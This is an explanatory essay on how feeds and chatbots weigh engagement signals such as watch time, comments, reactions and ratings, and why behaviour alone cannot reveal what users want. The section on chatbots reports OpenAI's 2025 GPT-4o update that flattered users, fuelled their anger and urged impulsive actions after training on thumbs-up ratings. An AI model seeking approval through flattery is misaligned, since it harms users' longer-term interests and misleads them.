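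This can change which of the four posts ranks first. If we use the last column as the chance of a high rating, the repair guide scores 60 × 0.80 = 48 valued seconds, the compilation 31.5, the quarrel 10 and the gossip 3. But time spent still counts, so a compilation that people watched for two and a half minutes would score 52.5 valued seconds and rank first again, even though about two thirds of its viewers wouldn't call it worth their time.

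YouTube has also found that ranking for watch time doesn't always maximize it. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid content, watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. YouTube sometimes overrules viewers' ratings as well as their behaviour. In the later post, it says a viewer may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that it doesn't want to recommend them.

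Outsiders can't easily tell how much each signal counts now. YouTube wouldn't tell Fortune (2019) whether it had abandoned watch time as a metric. Beaupré said in September 2026 that the aim is long-term value, which the company judges by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. He added that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own, and that the weights differ between people and even for one person at different times. For instance, viewing time may count for more on a television, and likes may count for more on a phone, where they are easier to give. Varying the weights could help a service respond to someone who wants different things in different moods. But he gave no figures, so nobody outside YouTube can work out which preference the system favors when a viewer's ratings conflict with what she watches.

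### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

In January 2018, Facebook instead shifted its focus from time spent to interaction. Mosseri (2018), then head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Zuckerberg said that research had found passive viewing worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

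Employees also discussed a reason the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. So the change was meant both to help users spend time with friends, a preference they might endorse on reflection, and to increase the activity the company was losing.

The new metric gave each interaction points: 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, 15 for a comment and 30 for a "significant" comment. A significant comment had at least five different tokens (words or pieces of words). The system then multiplied the total by a number that reflected how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. On this basic scale, a stranger's eight-word insult earned 9 points, which was less than the maximum of 15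 for a friend's one-word "Congratulations!" but far more than the maximum of 1 for a friend's like.

According to Metz, staff arrived at these numbers in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments to predict how many more posts their authors would then write. These methods measure what people want as authors and what keeps them posting, but not which posts readers would like to see. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society made a similar criticism, noting that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The survey also found that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Yet the points varied more by type, from 1 to 30, than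 by who interacted, since a stranger's interaction kept nearly a third of its value.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They write that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, time in the News Feed rose during 2018. Both may be true, since people also spend time on Facebook outside the News Feed. Nieman Lab (2018) reported Zuckerberg's figure of 50 million fewer hours a day, but he gave it in January 2018, so it must mostly reflect earlier changes and can't resolve the discrepancy.

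Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. One part of the change did what Zuckerberg had promised, because people found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

Publishers and political parties had noticed which posts earned comments. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while news videos and articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching users. Researchers at Facebook wrote in 2019 that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent because of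 the new algorithm. Both BuzzFeed and the party had an interest in their own reach, but Facebook's staff found related evidence. A memo from November 2018 showed that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of many of the 13 other popular publishers and sites in the memo. The late scroller's four replies about the bus lane would therefore have helped show the argument to other people and given the person who started it a reason to start another.

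Facebook staff proposed ways to reduce the side effects of the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric, but a proposal could be rejected for materially lowering the metric itself. One part of the formula raised posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests showed that reducing its influence on political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, by her account, added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

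The angry reaction is the clearest case of staff changing a weight and measuring what followed. Merrill and Oremus report that it counted for five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, and further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Some employees defended the signal, arguing that anger is a core human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes each. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff had consulted the communications department about whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", which suggests that setting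 weights is not a purely technical job.

After the cut, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. By rewarding angry reactions, the company had been promoting content that people disliked without increasing their activity. That result may not extend to comments. Angry reactions were rare, at about 429 million a week against 63 billion likes, so they were easy to give up, while comments were among the main things the company wanted to increase.

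### X's move towards reading time

The formula Twitter published in 2023 included no prediction of how long a person would pause on a post, and Narayanan counted this in its favour. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code X published in August 2026, the ranking score now includes 0.004 points for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post.

In October 2026 Musk announced two further changes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes one as a ranking model that predicts viewing time more accurately, and the other as a retrieval model that looks for posts people are likely to read to the end. A post that the retrieval model doesn't pick may never get a score. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* contrasts the new approach with reliance on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. X hasn't said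 how heavily it weights the new predictions relative to those signals.

Better predictions can change a feed even if every weight stays the same. Suppose X ranked the same four posts using only 5 points for a reply and 0.004 for each second. If the old model forecast the average of about 51 seconds for every post, time would add 0.205 points to each, and replies alone would decide the order. The quarrel would come first and the compilation last. With accurate forecasts, the scores are 0.56 for the quarrel, 0.385 for the compilation, 0.34 for the guide and 0.11 for the gossip, so the compilation rises from last place to second. If X also raised the weight on seconds above 0.0075, the compilation would overtake the quarrel. Meta describes a similar effect on Instagram, where it says better predictions of what people will watch next have led them to spend more time scrolling (Mehrotra, 2026,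 *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*).

Viewing time and completion rate can favour different posts. Nearly everyone may finish a joke that takes six seconds to read, while a long thread may keep people reading for a minute but lose most of them halfway. Finishing a post is probably a slightly better sign of interest than time spent viewing it, but neither measure distinguishes a clear explanation from a gripping quarrel. Giving more weight to viewing time could show the late scroller fewer quarrels and more compilations, which would serve her wish for calm but not her wish to stop.

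Musk had earlier named a target that would cover both. In January 2025 he wrote that X's goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negativity "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time" (Social Media Today, 2025). This is the right distinction for a user whose wants conflict, but to apply it a service has to find out which seconds people regret. Of the predictions JOPR lists, those closest to regret are for taps on "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports. These actions show annoyance with a post or its author, but a person can regret watching two hours of clips without being annoyed by any of them. With the October announcement, Musk shared a chart of "user active seconds", which he said were growing exponentially. The chart shows total time, and X has released no figure for how much of it users regret.

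X has also tried to change whose posts people reply to. In July 2026 it began to rank posts higher when the author and the reader follow each other, because, according to its head of product, Nikita Bier, the replies had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) describes the change as a small tweak. In the August code, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by these mutual contacts. If a mutual contact wrote the repair guide, its score rises to 0.24 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.64, which beats the quarrel. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed the same weights for every post. But if a mutual contact started the quarrel too, its score rises to 1.76, because the bonus adds most to the posts that are most likely to provoke a reply.

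### Ratings, long conversations and return visits in chatbots

A chatbot's developer has to choose among similar signals, even though a chatbot writes answers instead of ranking other people's posts. Suppose the late scroller asks a chatbot at midnight whether to send her neighbour a furious email about the bus lane. If it praises her courage and sharpens the insults in her draft, she may well give it a thumbs-up. That rating records whether the answer pleased her when she read it, but at breakfast she may wish the chatbot had told her to wait.

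Conversation length is at least as ambiguous as watch time. A long conversation can mean that the user was absorbed, that she was lonely or that the chatbot kept misunderstanding her question, and a very good answer may end the conversation at once. Return visits show that she expects something from the next conversation, but that could be reliable help or the comfort of hearing that she is right.

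OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when short-term approval has too much influence. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and soon found that it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

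The post-mortem describes a training process that resembles a ranking formula. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy further.

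This was an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A team that tests new signals one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went with the evaluations and the A/B test. It had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then tested it partly on the same thing, because its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences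 and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to pass such a test, even if it harms users' longer-term interests.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. A social network can reverse a bad weight by changing a number in its formula, but a chatbot's developer has to replace or retrain the model, because the weights have already shaped it through training.

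The company later called the release the wrong decision. It wrote that user feedback is critical but that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let more users volunteer to test new versions early.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also planned to offer several default personalities, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and no single default could suit them all. Offering a choice helps more when different people want different things than when one person wants praise at night and good advice by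 morning. She will also choose the personality at night, while she wants praise.

The post doesn't specify how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits would be easiest to collect, but a user who comes back every night for reassurance would count the same as one who comes back because last week's advice worked.

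## Why behaviour alone cannot show which preference was served

A long session, a reply or a return visit can come from either of two conflicting wants. Even a log of every pause and swipe by millions of people may not distinguish satisfied viewers from hooked ones, and Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model that shows why. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong in the model. The company sees what people do but not how happy they are. Similarly, a party host who finds an empty chip bowl has to decide whether to refill it without knowing whether the guests are glad they ate the chips.

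### From the bowl of chips to two formulas

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. Four numbers describe her situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, the forward-looking self, while system 2 still wants items.
- W is the value of leaving, meaning what system 2 would get from spending the time an item takes on something else, such as sleep.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
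- p is moreishness, the probability that an item makes system 1, the impulsive self, carry on to the next one.

System 2 controls the choice only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. In the party example, q determines how many chips the guest would eat if she chose each one deliberately, and p is how often she reaches for another without deciding to.

A visit has two phases. During the first, system 2 still wants items, and after each one there is a 1 − q chance that it stops wanting more. When an event has a fixed chance of happening at each step, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance. For example, it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. The first phase therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth v and takes up time worth W, so system 2 gains v − W per item.

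Once further items are worth nothing to system 2, the user would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to appeal to system 1. The chance that she watches at least one extra item is p, at least two is p², and so on, so on average she watches p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) extra items. She still loses W on each one.

Adding the two phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

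expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means system 2's net benefit from the visit. When system 2 decides whether to open the app, it takes its own later lapses into account. If the expected utility is negative, the user does not open the app and the session length is zero.

### One session length, two very different evenings

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, and that engineers test two changes to a feed.

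| Feed | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Absorbing | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

On the moreish feed, the user watches the five items she wanted and then four she didn't, each of which lowers her utility by 1. On the absorbing feed, she watches nine items and wants all of them. The company sees sessions grow from five items to nine in both tests, so it has no reason to prefer one change to the other, even though the moreish feed cuts her utility by four fifths and the absorbing feed nearly doubles it.

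The value of the items, v, doesn't appear in the formula for session length. If the original feed's items became twice as valuable, her utility would triple from 5 to 15, and she would still watch five of them.

The full distribution of session lengths can separate some feeds that the average can't, but not all of them, because p and q affect session length in the same way. If real users behaved exactly like the model, an analyst could tell the moreish feed from the absorbing one, because only 4 percent of sessions on the moreish feed would end after a single item, compared with 11 percent on the absorbing feed. But if v is 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives the user a utility of 14, while a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives a utility of 2, and both have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of six items.

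In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues compare the company's task to using sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long each ping takes to return. To turn that into a distance, he needs to know how sound travels through water, and more pings can't replace that knowledge. Similarly, a company can get better at predicting what someone will watch without learning whether she wanted to watch it. To learn that, it needs a theory of how people's wants turn into behaviour.

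### What happens when the company optimises

Engineers can't set p, q and v directly. They can choose items by observable features, such as topic, length and tone, and each choice produces some combination of p, q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that a company can reach the content manifold. Mixing two sources of content gives the weighted average of their parameters, so a feed that is half science videos and half gossip lies midway between the two. As the company tries different features, it moves around the manifold without knowing where it is, because it observes only how long people stay.

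The effect of optimising for engagement on users depends on which changes to the feed are possible. The table below starts from the original feed and raises moreishness. In the third column, nothing else changes. In the fourth, moreish items are also more valuable (v = 2 + 0.8p), as when a funnier clip is both better and makes it harder to stop watching.

| p | Session length if she visits | Utility if v stays at 2 | Utility if v rises with p |
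|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | she quits | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 14 | she quits | she quits |

If v stays at 2, each increase in p makes sessions longer and the user worse off, until she gives up the app. Sessions are therefore longest just before she quits, at p = 5/6, where a visit of ten items is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any starting values of q and v, as long as v is greater than W. A company that set out to please its users and maximised engagement by raising p would leave them with zero utility. Its experiments would keep appearing to succeed until users suddenly went "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

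If value rises along with moreishness, longer sessions go with higher utility up to p = 0.5. After that they go with lower utility, and engagement again peaks where utility reaches zero, at a p of just under 0.9. The company cannot tell from session lengths alone that it should have stopped at p = 0.5.

Engagement can also mislead when system 1 plays no part. Suppose a user wants to mend a tap and the site replaces a short, clear video with a long series. If q rises to 0.9 but v falls to 1.4, she watches ten items instead of five and her utility drops from 5 to 4. She stays in control throughout, but takes longer to get what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content gives users less utility than the best content would, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer with less valuable items. A team that deals only with compulsive scrolling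 may therefore miss part of the problem.

In the model, the "users want it" defence is roughly right when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Maximising engagement then gives users nearly the highest utility they could get. Kleinberg and colleagues liken such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and suggest, for example, that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one. Someone who wants to use the defence for a feed of short clips would have to show that the clips meet these conditions, which can't be done from session lengths.

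### Data that could tell the cases apart

Surveys are the most obvious remedy, but few people answer them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to check how far a company can trust its plentiful behavioural data. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower reported satisfaction, the company should rely less on engagement.

It can also compare satisfaction after short and long sessions on the same feed. On the absorbing feed above, a session of three items is worth 3 to the user and a session of thirty is worth 30. On the moreish feed, both are worth 1 on average, because a longer session contains more unwanted items as well as wanted ones. In general, as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is greater than q and eventually rises if q is greater than p. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

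Another question is how much people had meant to watch. A user who meant to watch five items and watched nine overshot by four. In the model the overshoot is p/(1 − p), so p must be 0.8. In Ahmed and colleagues' diary study, overshooting predicted regret better than session length did, which gives some reason to think the overshoot matters to people. But a company shouldn't simply minimise it, since it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

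The company may also already know how many people visit, which is useful. Suppose W is 1 for half the users and 1.2 for the other half, who have better things to do. On the original feed, everyone visits and watches five items. On the moreish feed, the busier half stays away and the rest watch an average of nine items, so average viewing across all users falls from 5 to 4.5. On the absorbing feed, everyone keeps visiting and the average rises to 9. Average session length counts only the people who visit, so it is nine items on both of these feeds and hides the difference.

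Changes to the interface can also test whether content is moreish. A suggested break makes little difference to someone who still wants to watch, but it gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people leave at a break, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay should have the opposite effect, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Showing more suggestions can also increase viewing for the wrong reason, because it raises the chance that at least one will tempt system 1. If each thumbnail has a 30 percent chance of tempting it, at least one out of five will do so 83 percent of the time.

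A real break may not work like the one in the model, though. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed, shown between one and five in the morning. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they liked, and that it adjusted their feeds after their responses to the reminders revealed this. A company that expected a break to reduce use might conclude that its videos weren't moreish, when it had only found something else that people would watch. To work as a test, a break has to be dull, and the company should keep people's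 responses to it out of the data that train the recommender.

Another possibility is to compare the choices people make quickly with those they make slowly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan and their colleagues describe an audit of two Facebook algorithms. The algorithm that orders the feed ranked posts by friends of another race or ethnicity lower, even after the auditors controlled for the user's interest in the content. Users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a related laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. A company could use slow choices to check what it has learned from fast ones, if it is willing to assume that slow choices are more trustworthy.

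Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two selves using behaviour alone. They object that users in the earlier model either visit or quit outright, so they let the rate of visits rise and fall with experience. Each visit makes another more likely for a while, and this effect is strong but fades quickly for moreish content, while it fades slowly for useful content. They prove that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to estimate how much a user responds to each kind of content. In simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users much more utility than ranking by engagement.

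This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the method depends on assuming that impulse fades faster. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addiction, in which someone may keep returning whatever her visits are like. But Allcott and colleagues found that people's habit of using social media was still measurably weaker weeks after they stopped being paid to use it less. If habits built by moreish content last that long, the method could count habitual returns as evidence of usefulness. Data on actual returns are also ambiguous. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people came back sooner after longer sessions. This held for all nine cut-offs, between 2 and 38 minutes, used to separate long sessions from short ones, but the data are observational and can't show why.

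### Holding back to steer the algorithm

Users who know that a service learns from their behaviour can try to change what it learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a theoretical paper that Ali Shirali published in October 2025, works out when this is worthwhile. In its example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her deliberate system 2 controls only whether she accepts a recommendation, not how long she then listens. The service plays whatever it predicts will keep her listening longest, based on what she and other listeners have accepted before.

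Suppose she listens to ten songs on average when she accepts the singer and four when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both, the service has no reason to play her calm music. To make calm music the better choice for the service, she has to accept the singer less than 40 percent of the time, and she gives up a song she would have enjoyed each time she refuses.

If most other listeners' behaviour favours the singer, she will do this only if she looks far enough ahead. Her horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, has to be longer than

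value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

If calm music is worth 10 to her at work and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead. Steering the service therefore takes the most patience when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one, because she gives up nearly as much with each refusal as she later gains from it. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time and gets the playlist that suits the service. But if enough listeners share her taste for calm, she can get calm music without looking that far ahead.

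The burden falls on the user, who has to give up songs to correct the service's estimate of her preferences. An easier way to object would help. If pressing a "not interested" button takes an effort of 0.2, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can show what she wants while still accepting some of the singer's songs.

Shirali's listener can refuse, but on a feed that plays automatically, looking at something already counts as engagement. Participants in the user study *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) described being unable to look away from content such as "rage bait", which the platform then took as a sign of interest. Users find this signal hard to withhold because they give it by failing to look away. Some participants blocked creators to avoid certain posts, but then also lost posts by those creators that they had wanted to see.

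When users change their behaviour to steer recommendations, that behaviour becomes even harder to interpret. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an online experiment in which users changed what they engaged with to influence later recommendations, and gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it. A service that treats the skip as dislike gets her preference wrong. Shirali's model avoids this problem because its service has a correct account of users' strategic behaviour and treats each session's purpose separately. A real service might take her skips during working hours as a sign that she no longer likes the singer, and stop playing him at the weekend.

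### How much depends on the assumptions

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each item is independent of the ones before it and that the feed doesn't adapt during a visit. Neither is true of most feeds. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) found in large-scale usage data that similarity between videos is a main cause of fatigue. The tenth compilation in a row is thus probably less moreish than the first, and a feed that varies its clips may keep people watching for longer. Accounting for these effects would change both formulas, and engagement might no longer peak at exactly zero utility. It would also make it harder to infer what a user wanted, because if p can change from one item to the next, there are more ways to explain the same session.

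The result that users end up with zero utility, rather than less, holds only if they can predict their own lapses. Suppose someone believes the original feed's moreishness has risen to 0.5 when it has risen to 0.9. She expects a visit of six items worth 4 to her, but gets fourteen items and a utility of −4. If she never corrects her estimate, she will keep coming back. Such mistakes are realistic, since Allcott and colleagues' participants also underestimated their future use. For these users, quitting doesn't limit the harm, and a company watching visitor numbers for warning signs won't see any. The same applies to people who stay because their friends do, since leaving is worth less to them while everyone else is on the app.

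The most important assumption for a designer is that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this as a point of view without trying to derive it from data. It determines the utility figures because it gives the four extra items on the moreish feed no value, however much system 1 enjoyed them. If we counted system 1's enjoyment of each extra item as worth 1, those items would no longer be a net loss, and the session would be worth 5 instead of 1. Whether system 2's preferences should count as the user's actual ones is a philosophical question, and a record of nine watched items is compatible with either answer.

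*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which items people choose rather than how long they stay, and it doesn't divide the user into two selves. In this model, each item has some enrichment, or inherent value, and some temptation, and people choose by a weighted mix of both. Recommending only enriching items can fail because people may not choose them. For example, one of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. To estimate the two qualities, the paper combines choices with ratings and assumes that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do. That is plausible, since rating a film usually takes more thought than starting one, but the choices themselves can't confirm it.

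*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) deals with the difficulty more openly. The mathematics quickly becomes intractable when a person's two systems disagree, so the paper assumes that the analyst already knows the best option from an outside ranking, such as the calorie content of foods. Somebody would have to supply such a ranking for a feed.

We cannot infer what a user wants from her behaviour without assuming something about how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this for behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by her wants and by a planner, the rule that turns those wants into actions, and prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. A user who scrolls late at night may want every clip she watches and act on her wants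 perfectly. She may want none of them and always do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no wants and scroll by reflex. All three accounts fit her log exactly, and more data would not rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the silly explanations by choosing the simplest one that fits, because the silly explanations are among the simplest. The sensible account, in which she wants some of the clips and sometimes lapses, takes longer to state because it has to specify when and how she lapses. Another account, about as simple as the sensible one, reverses all her wants and adds a planner that reverses them back. To choose between these accounts, we need to assume something about what people want or how they go wrong, and we can't learn that from watching them. Surveys don't entirely solve the problem, since answering is also behaviour. The answers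 tell us what she wants only if we assume that people who say they regret an evening usually mean it.

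## How to add signals for the preferences that engagement misses

In the example of the four posts, no set of positive weights on clicks, seconds and replies could put the friend's repair guide first. A designer who wants to serve the preference that the guide satisfies needs another signal. She would probably begin with the "not interested" button that her service already has, then try surveys, a model that predicts survey answers, requests in plain language, and finally a measure of whether people keep coming back. These signals record different preferences, so when she chooses among them she is again choosing which of a user's preferences to serve.

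### "Not interested" buttons

A user who taps "not interested" or "show less" disliked an item enough to stop scrolling and object. The tap is a stated preference, but an impulsive one about a single item. A service can act on the tap directly. For example, Meta, as quoted by Social Media Today, says that choosing "Show Less" on a reel temporarily lowers its ranking score. A service can also train a model to predict which items each user would object to, and give that prediction a negative weight.

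The second approach can work even when taps are rare. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. According to internal Facebook documents from 2022 that it cites, people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Yet when Facebook added a prediction of dislike to its ranking, based on signals such as taps on the X in the corner of a post, its "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

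The button is easy to build, but few people use it. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform raised participation up to tenfold with changes such as prompts and more visible controls. Defaults matter even more. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

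Because so few people tap the button, the model mostly learns what a vocal minority dislikes. Some of these people also report or block posts to lower their ranking for everyone else, so some platforms cap the effect of these signals. A tap is also ambiguous, since the late scroller might object to bus lanes or to shouting. In October 2026, Facebook began rolling out follow-up questions after a tap on "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). But she won't be asked about the compilation she can't stop watching, because she never taps the button on it.

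### Using one trusted signal to weigh the others

A designer who trusts a "See less often" button more than clicks or replies can use it to estimate how strongly clicks and replies indicate value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a method for this and applied it to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. They assumed that a user either values an item or doesn't, and that this affects what she does with it but can't be observed directly. They then chose one signal, the anchor, whose relation to value they thought they knew. Their anchor was a tap on "See less often", and they assumed that nobody taps it on a tweet she values.

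Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose a service sends a million notifications, users value half of them, and users tap "See less often" on 10,000. By assumption, all the taps fall on the 500,000 unvalued notifications, so an unvalued notification has a 2 percent chance of a tap. Users replied to 10,000 notifications and tapped "See less often" on 140 of those, or 1.4 percent. If we assume that replying makes no difference to the chance of a tap on an unvalued notification, then

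share of replied-to items that are unvalued = tap rate on replied-to items ÷ tap rate on unvalued items

This gives 1.4 ÷ 2, or 70 percent, so a reply would be a bad sign.

The calculation goes wrong because people usually look at something before they object to it. Suppose users clicked on 100,000 notifications and tapped "See less often" on 7,000 of those. The same formula gives 7 ÷ 2, or 350 percent, as the share of clicked notifications that users didn't value. When Milli and colleagues tried a model that ignored such links between behaviours, it likewise produced negative probabilities of value for almost every behaviour.

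The remedy is to compare the notifications people replied to with other notifications they clicked on. That requires knowing how many clicked notifications were unvalued, so the researchers also used data on notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued none of these and half of the ones Twitter's algorithm chose. Suppose users click on 7 percent of the random notifications. They should then also click on 7 percent of the 500,000 unvalued notifications the algorithm chose, which is 35,000 clicks. The other 65,000 clicks must be on valued notifications, so a click indicates value 65 percent of the time. All 7,000 taps that go with a click fall on the 35,000 unvalued notifications, which gives a tap rate of 20 percent. The tap rate for replied-to notifications is 1.4 percent, which is 7 percent of that rate, so 7 percent of them were unvalued and a reply indicates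 value 93 percent of the time.

The invented numbers give results close to the real estimates, which came from three days of Twitter data:

| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0 |
| Clicked on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 0.80 |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
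| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

The method also accounts for combinations of signals, which a weighted sum can't. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user opened it from a notification on her phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker if she was already in the app when she clicked (0.64). A service can use the estimated chance of value as its ranking target instead of hand-set weights, and re-estimate it when users' habits change.

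Milli and colleagues make four assumptions about the anchor, which is a tap on "See less often". The first is that nobody taps it on a tweet she values. A user who taps it because she has already seen a good tweet three times violates this assumption. The second is that value affects the chance of a tap, whatever else the user has done. The third is that the tap doesn't influence her other behaviour, which is plausible because it usually comes last. The fourth is that a tap indicates the same thing about value whether or not she clicked first.

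The assumption about the random notifications is probably the weakest. If the algorithm had learned to choose notifications that attract clicks, people would click on its choices more often for reasons other than value, such as a catchy first line. The method would count those extra clicks as value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and call the step a rough heuristic. They tested their estimates only by checking whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order. They reported no engagement figures, because engagement can't show whether a measure of value that is meant to differ from it is accurate. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers.

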